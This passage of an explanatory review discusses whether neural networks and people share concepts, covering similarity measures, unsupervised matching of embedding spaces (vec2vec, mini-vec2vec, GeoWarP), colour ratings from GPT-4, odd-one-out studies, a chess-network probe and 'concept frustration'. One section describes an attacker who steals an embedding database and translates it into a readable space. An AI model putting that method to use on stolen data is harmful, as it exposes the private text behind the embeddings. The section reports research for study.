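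Some of the vision networks depended more directly on human categories. One family learned from pictures that people had sorted into named classes. Another, called CLIP, learned to match pictures with text. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP networks agreed with language models more than other vision networks did, but that this agreement fell when the CLIP networks were trained further to classify images.

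The physical world could produce the same agreement, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. Huh and colleagues found a small piece of evidence for this. They estimated how similar colours are in two ways, from how often the colours occur together in images and from language models trained on text. Both estimates roughly matched how similar the colours look to people. The text came from writers with human colour vision, but the image result doesn't depend on anyone's words. It still depends on cameras designed for human eyes and on what people chose to photograph.

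Networks might also agree because of how engineers build them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that suit the available hardware. These practices could make networks converge even if very different kinds of intelligence were possible.

What the agreement implies depends on its cause. If human data produced it, the agreement supports the shared-understanding account for models trained on such data, but gives no reason to expect the same from a system that learned from something else. If the physical world produced it, the account could apply much more widely. If similar engineering produced it, networks might share distinctions that no person makes.

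To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare networks whose training data share no human source, and none of these studies did so for large networks. Networks that model atoms and materials come closer, since they don't learn from captions or snapshots. Shi and colleagues describe two studies of such networks with conflicting results. Edamadaka and colleagues found that certain networks represented whole structures in very similar ways, while Li and Walsh found almost no overlap when they compared the neighbours of single atoms. The studies used different measures and kinds of activation, and Shi and colleagues suggest repeating both measures on the same samples.

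### What agreement between networks says about people

Neighbour overlap involves no human judgement, so two networks can score well by sharing a concept that is alien to people. For each chest X-ray, both networks might place the same ten others closest to it, even though radiologists couldn't say what those X-rays have in common. Researchers study separately whether people group things as networks do, by collecting people's judgements of similarity.

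The best evidence here for the shared-understanding account comes from the ImageNet classes, which people defined. When Koepke and colleagues reduced each class to its average activation, the order of the distances between classes correlated at 0.79 between vision and language networks, compared with 0.94 between the two least similar vision networks. So networks trained on different kinds of data arrange many human categories in roughly the same way. But because the researchers chose the categories, this result can't show how many other distinctions the networks make, or whether people would recognise them.

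On the relational account, how many concepts a vision network and a language model share depends on which relations count. These studies show that they share hardly any if exact distances fix a concept, but a great many if rough neighbourhoods are enough. The experiments can't show which standard is right, but they make it harder to say that "the relations" match without specifying which ones.

The comparisons of images with text did not test the account's bolder prediction, that relations alone can show which item in one system corresponds to which in another. In every comparison, the researchers already knew which caption belonged to which image. Working out the matches without that knowledge is much harder.

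## Matching two systems with no known correspondences

Suppose a researcher has two unlabelled clouds of points, one from each of two networks, and wants to know which region of one corresponds to which region of the other. She can use only the positions of the points in each cloud relative to one another. If she succeeds, relations alone are enough to identify the networks' states, so this is the most direct test of the relational account. In these experiments, researchers use the true pairs only to score the finished matching.

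Matching can fail even when the two structures are identical. If a cloud of points is symmetrical, like four evenly spaced points on a line, a wrong matching can preserve every distance.

### Anchors

A few known correspondences make the problem much easier. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed describing each item by its similarities to a fixed set of anchors instead of by its coordinates. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, compares the anchors to landmarks on a map. If a network gives item $z$ the activation $E(z)$, the item's relative representation under anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$ is

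$$r(z) = \big[\mathrm{sim}(E(z), E(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{sim}(E(z), E(a_k))\big],$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is usually the cosine of the angle between two activations. Suppose the anchors are three passages, about sailing, tax and jazz, and that a passage about yacht insurance has similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to them. A second network may give all four passages completely different coordinates. But if its space is a rotated copy of the first, the three similarities will be the same, because rotation doesn't change angles. With enough varied anchors, the list of similarities picks out the passage in either network.

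Someone still has to know that the anchors are the same passages on both sides. Later methods try to find the anchors from the structure itself.

### Translating between text models

An embedding model turns a whole passage into one list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who steals a database of embeddings made by an unknown model that he can't run, though he can run a different model. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate embeddings from the unknown model's space into the known model's space.

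Jha and colleagues trained the translator on two sets of a million short passages from Wikipedia-based data, with no passage in both sets. One part of the training pushes translated embeddings to be indistinguishable from real ones. This alone isn't enough, because the translator could turn the embedding of every football passage into a realistic embedding of a chemistry passage. So the training also penalises the translator if an embedding changes when translated there and back, or if the similarities between passages change in translation. When they removed either penalty for one pair of models, the success rate fell from 91 per cent to zero.

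To measure success, they translated a passage's embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other space was the same passage. Among five text models there are 20 ordered pairs. Six of these pairs needed no translation, because the models shared a base design and their raw embeddings already matched 99 to 100 per cent of the time. For the other 14, the raw embeddings matched almost never, and vec2vec's results depended heavily on the text:

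| Test | Correct passage ranked first |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets (only 800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |

Medical records use vocabulary that hardly occurs in the training passages, and they probably resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, so identifying the right one takes finer detail. Results were also weaker with CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text. Translating into or out of CLIP's space ranked the right passage first between 0 and 72 per cent of the time, depending on the other model.

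vec2vec needs plenty of data, too. With only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models it was right 1 per cent of the time, and with 50,000 it was right 81 per cent of the time. And the training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues reported the best of several attempts. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, later reran vec2vec on ten pairs of text models, with 250,000 passages on each side, and averaged over all attempts. Five of the ten pairs came out at or near chance. The published success rates therefore show that a good translation exists, but not that someone without the answers would reliably find it.

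Dar's mini-vec2vec is much more reliable and also much simpler. It divides each model's embeddings into 20 clusters of similar passages and treats the centres of the clusters as anchors. It then has to work out which centre in one model goes with which in the other. If $S^A_{ij}$ is the similarity between centres $i$ and $j$ in the first model, and $S^B$ is the same table for the second, it looks for the pairing $\pi$ that maximises

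$$\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

In an invented example, the first model has clusters about football, athletics and chemistry. Football and athletics have a similarity of 0.8, football and chemistry 0.1, and athletics and chemistry 0.3 (perhaps because of doping). The second model has three unnamed clusters, with similarities of 0.7 between $a$ and $b$, 0.2 between $a$ and $c$, and 0.4 between $b$ and $c$. Pairing football with $a$, athletics with $b$ and chemistry with $c$ scores $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.70$, counting each pair of clusters once. Swapping football and athletics scores 0.66, and the other four pairings score 0.55 or less. So chemistry is easy to match, but a little noise could swap football and athletics.

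Any single matching may contain such mistakes, so mini-vec2vec repeats the clustering and matching 30 times. It then describes every passage by its similarities to all the matched centres and uses these descriptions to find provisional partners in the other model. It fits a rotation to these pairs and improves it over many rounds.

Dar tested this on the same 20 pairs of models with 60,000 passages, and it ranked the right passage first 96 to 100 per cent of the time. A run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair of models often gave a worse solution until he increased the number of clusters to 30, but even the worse runs were right about 90 per cent of the time.

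This is strong evidence for the relational account's prediction. A map close to a pure rotation can do very little to create a match where none exists. Newman's objection doesn't apply, because the relation is fixed in advance and the test passages weren't used to fit the map. But all five models learned from human text to do much the same job.

### Pictures and captions

Schnaus and colleagues tried the harder case of matching a vision network with a language model. They used MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. They gave their method, GeoWarP, the pictures from one half of the training collection and the captions from the other half, so no caption described any of the pictures. It works as follows:

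1. **Cluster each space.** Take up to 10,000 embeddings at random from each side, and divide each sample into 30 clusters.
2. **Match the clusters.** Find the pairing of picture clusters with caption clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best, as measured by CKA. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ possible pairings, so this takes a good search algorithm.
3. **Repeat.** Do the first two steps 30 times with fresh samples and average the results.
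4. **Fit a rotation.** Use the averaged result to give individual pictures provisional captions, one each, and find the rotation that brings pictures closest to their captions.
5. **Refine.** Rotate a fresh batch of pictures, pair them with captions again by closeness, and refit the rotation. Do this 100 times.

Steps 4 and 5 search for a rotation $W$ and a pairing $T$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\|W x_i - y_j\|^2,$$

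where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_j$ is a caption and $T_{ij}$ is zero unless the two are paired. Either half of the problem is easy once the other is solved. If you know the pairs, there is a formula for the best rotation, and if you know the rotation, standard algorithms find the best pairs. With neither, everything depends on where you start, which is why the clusters matter so much.

Schnaus and colleagues compared ways to start matching one vision network to one language model. They scored each by the average share of samples that ended up closer than the true match, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A random start followed by matching individual items by their distances gave 0.43, hardly better than guessing. Matching clusters gave 0.076, and refinement reduced this to 0.020.

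Most pairs of networks did worse than that one. The averages below cover seven vision networks and three language models, tested on 40,504 pictures not used in the fitting. The last column converts each score into a number of wrong candidates.

| Method | Share closer than the true match | Wrong candidates closer, out of 40,503 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5 | about 20,250 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.223 | about 9,030 |
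| GeoWarP | 0.154 | about 6,240 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million matched pairs | 0.0006 | about 24 |

GeoWarP beat mini-vec2vec on 17 of the 21 pairs of networks, while vec2vec was mostly close to chance. When the captions came from a different collection, GeoWarP's average worsened to 0.236. Most of that decline came from one way of extracting embeddings from a language model, which also worked badly with the second collection's own pictures. So the method doesn't depend on the captions describing the same photographs.

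On average, 6,240 wrong candidates were closer than the right one, so the method is no use for finding the caption of a particular picture. It is much better at identifying what kind of thing a picture shows. Schnaus and colleagues rotated new pictures into the language model's space and chose the nearest class name. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as ships and frogs, this was right 47.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On two collections with 100 classes each, GeoWarP put the right class among its first five choices 30.1 per cent of the time (CIFAR-100) and 26.5 per cent of the time (ImageNet-100), compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

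The networks' representations seem to match mainly at this coarse level. When Schnaus and colleagues clustered pictures and captions jointly, the cluster centres were arranged much more similarly in the two spaces than the items within a single cluster were. A better matching algorithm might therefore improve the average, but it couldn't recover fine distinctions that the two spaces arrange differently.

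### What a few anchors add

GeoWarP can also use known pairs, both to match clusters and to fit the rotation. With up to 20 known pairs, its error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best rival method's with the same pairs. Its error was still 3.2 times lower at 100 pairs, but the advantage had almost disappeared at 1,000. Most rival methods needed 100 to 500 known pairs to do as well as GeoWarP did with none.

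To see what the pairs contributed, Schnaus and colleagues connected the rotation to an image generator that had never learned from text. They gave the generator captions rotated into the vision network's space. Another program then answered questions about the resulting pictures, such as whether they contained a certain object. Without any known pairs, 59 per cent of the answers agreed with the caption, and the pictures usually showed the right sort of scene. With 100 pairs, agreement rose to 69 per cent and individual objects became more accurate. Real photographs scored 87 per cent. The language model used here had seen MS COCO captions in training. With a different model that hadn't seen them, agreement rose from 44 per cent without pairs to 65 per cent with 100.

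A hundred anchors is far fewer than CLIP's 400 million pairs. This fits the earlier suggestion that a few known correspondences can determine many others.

### Predicting when matching will work

GeoWarP succeeded more often when the two spaces were already more alike. Across the combinations of vision network, language model and caption collection, CKA accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in results and neighbour overlap for 40 per cent. Schnaus and colleagues found a similar relationship across 14 pairs of systems from seven fields, including biology, medicine and astronomy. For example, matching failed completely for galaxy images and galaxy spectra, where CKA was only 0.18.

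This comparison favours CKA, since GeoWarP begins by maximising CKA between clusters. Schnaus and colleagues used an estimator of CKA designed to be unbiased, but unlike Gröger and colleagues, they didn't calibrate the scores by shuffling. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the relational account. Two spaces that nobody can match despite their very similar relations would be a problem for that account. The closest case was a comparison of gene activity with surface proteins in the same cells, where CKA was 0.96 but the error averaged 0.22 and varied widely from run to run.

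The symmetry problem arose with real data in another comparison of cells, where one space recorded gene activity and the other recorded which parts of the DNA were accessible. In a typical run, GeoWarP separated four cell types cleanly but matched two of them with each other. The matching would have looked perfect to someone who checked only how cleanly the groups separated.

A researcher can't use CKA to predict whether matching will work, because calculating it requires the true pairs. Schnaus and colleagues say nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone. This is a serious limitation for someone trying to interpret an unfamiliar system, because a failed matching still produces a partner for every point.

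### Matching people's colours with GPT-4's

People's similarity judgements also form a structure, so the same test can compare a person with a model. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, did this for 93 colours. In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision rated how different the two colours in a pair looked, on a scale from 0 to 7. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, identifying each colour by its hex code, a string such as #FF0000 that gives the amounts of red, green and blue.

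They then removed the labels and looked for the matching that best preserved the ratings. If $D_{ij}$ is the difference between colours $i$ and $j$ for people, and $D'_{kl}$ is the difference between colours $k$ and $l$ for the model, they minimised

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\, \Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl},$$

where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is roughly the probability that the people's colour $i$ is the model's colour $k$. The sum is large when two colours that look alike to people are matched with two that the model rates as very different. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times and kept the solution with the lowest sum, without looking at which colours it had matched correctly.

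As a control, they repeated the test with two standard formulas for the distance between colours. RGB distance compares the amounts of red, green and blue directly, and LAB distance is meant to approximate how different two colours look.

| Matched with people's ratings | Correlation when the pairs are known | Colours matched correctly without the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB distance | 0.71 | 4.3% |
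| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distance | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Guessing would match about 1 per cent of the colours correctly. GPT-4 didn't succeed just by converting the hex codes into RGB or LAB distances, since neither set of distances could be matched with people's ratings. When GPT-3.5 made mistakes, it tended to match a colour with a similar one.

The LAB result shows that an overall correlation can reveal little about individual items. LAB's correlation with people's ratings was nearly as high as GPT-4's, but almost none of its colours were matched correctly. Kawakita and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a correlation of 0.95 reflected only agreement about broad categories.

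But a low matching rate is hard to interpret too. Kawakita and colleagues also had ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness, and matched only 7.5 per cent of their colours with those of people with typical vision. This doesn't mean that the two groups share only seven of the 93 colour concepts. A relational theorist could say that colour blindness changes the relations among colours, and so changes the concepts somewhat. But a modest change in those relations can make the matching rate fall sharply, so the rate is a poor measure of how much two systems have in common.

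The study also compared what GPT-4 wrote, not its activations, which weren't available. A model might give human-like ratings because it has learned what people say about colours, even if its internal representations of colours are arranged differently. Kawakita and colleagues note that shared language and culture may explain some of the agreement, since the participants came from an English-speaking region and the models presumably learned mostly from English.

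### Knowing one side

In all these experiments, somebody already understood one of the two systems. Jha's attacker could read the stolen embeddings only because he could run the other model on text of his own choosing. GeoWarP could name the contents of a picture only because points in the language model's space were already attached to English words. If the researcher understood neither system, she couldn't learn what any of their states are about, even from a perfect matching.

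Matching is also biased towards whatever the two systems have in common. Once GeoWarP has rotated a picture into the language model's space, some caption is always nearest, even if none describes what the vision network was tracking. An alien concept would therefore receive the closest human description and look like a slightly inaccurate match. To notice the problem, a researcher would have to check how good the match is and whether the neighbouring items also correspond.

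She can do this if she knows some of the true pairs, as she usually does with a language model. It makes sense for her to use a few of her own inputs as anchors and test the result on others she has held back. That test would expose a swap like the one between the two types of cell.

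## How closely models' concepts match human judgements

Two networks can agree about which things are alike and still disagree with people. The shared-understanding account predicts that models will mostly group things as people do. Testing this takes a large number of human judgements, which many of the biggest studies collect with a simple task from psychology.

### The odd-one-out task

A participant sees photographs of three objects, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and picks the one least like the other two, which leaves the pair she finds most alike. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object supplies a context. People may pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but they may pair the milk with wine when wine replaces the table.

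The standard collection, THINGS, has 1,854 objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), 12,340 people have made 4.7 million choices about triplets of these objects. About 1.06 billion triplets are possible, so people have judged fewer than 1 in 200 of them.

To predict the rest, researchers build a similarity space. Each object $i$ gets a list $x_i$ of numbers, none of them negative, with one number for each dimension. The similarity of two objects is $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$, which is large when both score highly on the same dimensions. The probability that someone pairs $i$ with $j$ and leaves out $k$ is

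$$P(i,j \mid k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

A computer adjusts the lists until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible, with a penalty that keeps most of the numbers close to zero. People interpret each dimension only afterwards, by looking at the objects that score highest on it and saying what they have in common.

Here is an invented space with two dimensions, which someone has named "food" and "drink":

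| Object | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

The similarity of tomato and milk is 1.5. With the table as the third object, the chance that someone pairs them is $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+1+1)$, or about 0.69. With wine as the third object, the chance drops to 0.20, even though the similarity of tomato and milk is unchanged, because milk and wine are more similar, at 2.75.

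Some effects of context are harder to capture. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who rejected geometric theories of similarity in 1977 because people's judgements change with context and aren't always symmetric. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can predict judgements very well if the dimensions can stretch or shrink with each context. If he was right, a person has many slightly different maps of the same concepts, and a study that compares a model with a single human map is comparing it with an average.

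### Dimensions in people and in models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the task to a language model and to a multimodal model, which takes in images as well as text. They collected 4.7 million judgements from the models on the same 1,854 objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now old. The resulting spaces each had 66 dimensions. Some dimensions concerned the kind of object, such as "animal-related", and others its appearance, such as "fine-grained pattern". The spaces also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal model's choices were closer to people's than the language model's were.

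Du and colleagues conclude that models' object concepts share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them. Mahner and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the differences in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They studied VGG-16, an older network that classifies photographs. In each triplet of photographs, they counted the pair with the most similar activations as the network's choice. They fitted one space to 20 million of these choices and another to the 4.7 million human choices.

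People's choices produced 68 dimensions and the network's produced 70. Raters found the meaning unclear for five of the human dimensions (7.35 per cent) and six of the network's (8.57 per cent), so they could make some sense of more than 90 per cent of each set.

The network and people relied on different dimensions, so this result supports the shared-understanding account less than it seems to. The network's dimensions mostly concerned visual properties, while people relied much more on what kind of thing an object is. Mahner and colleagues also found triplets where people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. For example, a person and a network might both pair an orange with an apple and leave out a book, the person because both are fruit and the network because both are round. Given an orange, a tennis ball and a banana, they would probably disagree.

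The method also makes nameable dimensions likely, whatever the network is doing. The objects all have ordinary names. The fitting procedure rules out negative numbers and discourages small ones, which tends to produce dimensions with a recognisable theme. Raters who see only a dimension's top-scoring images can find a theme that doesn't predict its scores on other images. The number of dimensions also isn't a count of concepts, since the 2019 version of the method found only 49 dimensions in people's choices.

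*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) extended this kind of analysis to many vision models. Three multimodal language models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, described 1,059 dimensions from grids of 64 images. They recognised close-ups of food in one grid and round objects in another, but some grids mixed animals, food, vehicles and people, and the model describing them found no common theme. Such a dimension could be an alien concept, a mixture of familiar ones, or noise.

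### Where vision models depart from people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that one vision network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits. Most people see little in common between a lizard and a tomato, but photographs of lizards and plants can share colours, textures and backgrounds. The researchers suspected that such networks represent broad categories, such as animals, especially badly.

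To test this, they collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. In the first, the three images come from broadly different categories. In the second, all three belong to one category and differ only subtly. In the third, two belong to one category and the other lies outside it. The table shows the share of triplets on which each network agreed with the majority of people, before and after Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained it. Random guessing would produce 33 per cent agreement.

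| Triplet | One person compared with the majority | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Within one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Across a category boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

On broad categories, the worst network did barely better than guessing. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision networks on all three kinds of triplet, but worse than the retrained networks. The retrained networks could agree with the majority more often than a typical person does, because the majority averages out individual quirks.

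Muttenthaler and colleagues began the retraining with one strong vision network. They fitted a linear map to its activations so that the similarities between the mapped activations predicted people's choices on THINGS. This "teacher" agreed with 61.7 per cent of held-out human choices, out of a possible maximum of about 66.7 per cent. It then labelled a huge number of new triplets of ImageNet photographs, and the other networks learned to reproduce its choices and its confidence in them. After retraining, the networks represented lizards as closer to other animals than before. The correlations between the networks' uncertainty about broad triplets and people's response times also rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

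The teacher's success shows that a strong network can hold most of the information behind people's judgements even if its raw distances don't reflect them. Comparing only raw distances may therefore underestimate how much a model and a person have in common. Newman's objection doesn't apply, because the map also predicted choices it wasn't fitted to. But, as with any probe, recovering the human arrangement doesn't show that the original network uses it.

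These results only seem to conflict with the comparisons of vision networks with language models, which found more agreement about rough neighbourhoods than about fine detail, because "rough" has a different meaning in the two kinds of study. A vision network can group photographs of football matches because they look alike, but dogs and fish look very different, and the only reason to group them is what they have in common as animals.

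### Words learned without a body

Language models don't have to rely on appearances, but a model trained only on text has never smelled or touched anything. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales with people's ratings from two large surveys. Seven scales covered properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is and how easily it calls up a mental image. Six covered the senses, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered movements of parts of the body, such as the torso.

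The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Xu and colleagues compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, and used the agreement between one person and another as a benchmark. They counted the cases where they found no evidence that a model fell short of it:

| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
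| Bodily movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues also compared relations between words. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are also considered. For each group of scales, they compared the models' distances between words with people's, much as Laakso and Cottrell compared their colour networks. Agreement was again highest for the scales not tied to the body. It was lowest for movement in the GPT models, and about equally low for the senses and movement in Google's models.

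GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, agreed with people more closely than GPT-3.5 and PaLM did on visual scales and on touch. The models differ in other ways too, so the images may not be the only reason. Xu and colleagues also cite research showing that people born blind can have concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people. Language can evidently make up for much missing experience, though blind people have bodies and other senses to draw on.

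The implications for interpreting a text-trained model depend on the account of concepts. A shared-understanding theorist can say that the model has our concept of a flower but lacks some information about flowers. A relational theorist would say that weaker links to smell and touch make the model's concept somewhat different from ours, and that the label "flower" will mislead most on questions about those links.

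### Compression and detail

People and models may also differ in how much they simplify. Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, give the example of someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground and remembers "big scary dog near kids". The shorter version is easier to store but leaves out the breed. Every system of concepts has to balance brevity against detail, and Shani and colleagues used information theory to compare that balance in language models and in people's categories.

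They found that the models formed broad categories similar to people's but captured finer distinctions poorly, such as how typical an item is of its category. By their measures, the models compressed more aggressively than people, who kept more detail than efficient compression requires. Unlike the vision networks, these language models did better on broad categories than on fine ones.

Shani and colleagues describe their measures as a proxy that doesn't cover every aspect of human abstraction. People need concepts to act, explain and talk to one another, and detail that seems wasteful on a compression measure may be useful for those purposes. The result is good evidence that models and people organise categories differently, but it doesn't identify any distinction that models make and people lack.

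### Newer models

Later models haven't closed the gap. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on many psychological tests, which cover much more than concepts. The scores below measure how well each model's typical answers follow people's, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
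| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.2 is much closer to people than the older GPT-4o on images, but no closer on text. By contrast, *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that similarity to people increased with model size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Of the ten dimensions of meaning in that study, the models differed from people most on animacy (how alive something is). Muttenthaler and colleagues' networks also had trouble grouping animals together, although they had learned from pictures.

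A model can rate individual items much as people do and still differ from them on how the items relate to each other. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), people and models rated sentences that included sarcasm and slang. The models' ratings followed people's fairly closely, but their pattern of similarities between sentences matched people's less well. Some drop is expected, because comparing two ratings combines the errors in both. But this also applies when comparing people with each other, and the models agreed with people consistently less than people agreed with each other.

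### What answers can show about concepts

If a model agrees with people on thousands of varied triplets, it must have the information needed to tell the objects apart in roughly the way people do. Such agreement is evidence for the shared-understanding account, and it lets a researcher predict the model's answers to similar questions. But the model may still use different distinctions from people, as did the network that relied mostly on appearance.

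It also doesn't show that the model uses those distinctions for anything else. Xu and colleagues asked the models how exciting *human beings* think each word is. As with GPT-4's colour ratings, a model could answer well just by knowing what people tend to say. The poor results for smell and movement are more striking for this reason, because there the models failed even to predict what people would say. But we can learn less from the good results about how a model represents words when it isn't being asked about people.

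In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Bruna and colleagues say that a language model may have recovered some human-like structure if its internal representations place "man" and "king" in the same relation as "woman" and "queen", but that this doesn't guarantee it uses the concepts as people do.

As with the ImageNet classes, researchers choose the objects, words and scales, so these tests are unlikely to reveal a distinction that nobody thought to ask about.

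### Human concepts inside a chess network

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts inside a chess-playing transformer. The network has 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers took positions that experts had labelled with one of six strategic themes, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (a square where a knight is hard to drive away). They then trained probes to detect each theme from the activations in four of the network's 18 layers (2, 5, 10 and 15).

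In the early layers, the probes were correct up to about 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was mostly between 50 and 65 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network shifts from human-like concepts to "alien representations" as it computes a move.

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings are useless. They describe the drop in accuracy as 10 to 20 per cent, but their detailed results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the theme and the probe. The network itself plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, so it may well rely on familiar arrangements of pieces. But the probes had also learned from standard positions, which could explain part of the drop. Probes trained only on Chess960 did worse still on several themes,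 perhaps because they had only 240 labelled positions to learn from.

The decline in the deeper layers has several explanations that don't involve alien concepts:

- **The probe may have failed.** Two of the three probes read the activation at a single position in the input. The third read all 79 positions, including that one, so it could in principle have matched the second. On standard chess it scored 12 to 17 points lower. The information was there, and the probe didn't find it.
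- **The information may have changed form.** A later layer might spread a theme over several positions or encode it in a way that a simple probe can't read.
- **The network may have finished with it.** Its last layers have to produce a probability for a move. A player who has decided to put a knight on e5 no longer needs to keep the reason in mind.
- **There may be no concept to find.** The network could rely on many small patterns that happen to go along with a theme in ordinary games.

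Lomasov and colleagues searched only for six human themes, so they could discover that those were missing but not what had replaced them. To show that a network has an alien concept, a researcher would need to find a distinction in its activations, show by intervention that the network uses it, and show that people's best descriptions fail to predict it. Researchers studying AlphaZero, another chess program, started from its own concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

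The study also does not show that stronger play causes concepts to become less human, because it compares early and late layers of the same network, which do different jobs. Comparing networks of different strengths would be a better test.

### Concept frustration

People may be able to tell that a human list of concepts is incomplete before they know what is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, her distance from the North Pole and her distance from the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, one distance always increases as the other decreases. At the equator she is about 10,000 kilometres from each pole, and if she travels 1,000 kilometres north, the distances become about 9,000 and 11,000.

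If she could travel halfway to the centre of the Earth, both distances would shrink to 5,000 kilometres, measured along the smaller sphere at that depth. This would make no sense to her because she lacks the concept of depth. Once she had it, the other two concepts would fit together again. Parisini and colleagues call a hidden concept "frustrating" if it affects the task and upsets the expected relations among known concepts in this way.

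To measure frustration, they compare two sets of directions in activation space. One set comes from a concept bottleneck model, which has to base its decision on a list of concepts that people chose. The other comes from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Ordinary similarity between directions would count many differences that have nothing to do with the task, so they weight the comparison by a matrix

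$$F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,gg^\top,$$

where $p$ is the probability that a separate classifier gives to one of the two possible answers, and $g$ is the direction in which changing the activation affects its answer most. The average covers activations on which this classifier is fairly undecided. The similarity of directions $u$ and $v$ is then

$$S(u,v) = \frac{u^\top F v}{\sqrt{u^\top F u}\,\sqrt{v^\top F v}},$$

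which runs from −1 to 1. Two known concepts $q_1$ and $q_2$ are frustrated by a feature $d$ if

$$\mathrm{sign}\,S(q_1,q_2) \neq \mathrm{sign}\big(S(q_1,d)\,S(q_2,d)\big).$$

Two people with a common enemy should be on the same side, so the triplet is frustrated if they are also enemies. The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest value of $|S(q_1,d)\,S(q_2,d)|$ among the features that frustrate it, or zero if none do. Suppose the two polar distances have a similarity of −0.5, and a depth feature has similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 to them. The product of the depth feature's similarities is +0.2, which differs in sign from the −0.5 between the polar distances, so the score is 0.2.

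A frustrated triplet breaks a rule of thumb about how concepts go together, not a rule of logic, although Parisini and colleagues call frustration a contradiction. Three arrows on a flat page, for example, can all point away from one another if each is at 120 degrees to the other two. Frustration is therefore a reason to look for a missing concept, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

They tested the measure in three ways:

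1. **Simulated worlds.** A model had to judge whether buried treasure lay within a certain distance, using only the two polar distances as known concepts. Across 50 simulations of each world, frustration was higher on a round Earth, where depth changes both distances, than on a flat one, where it changes neither. Ordinary similarity showed no significant difference.
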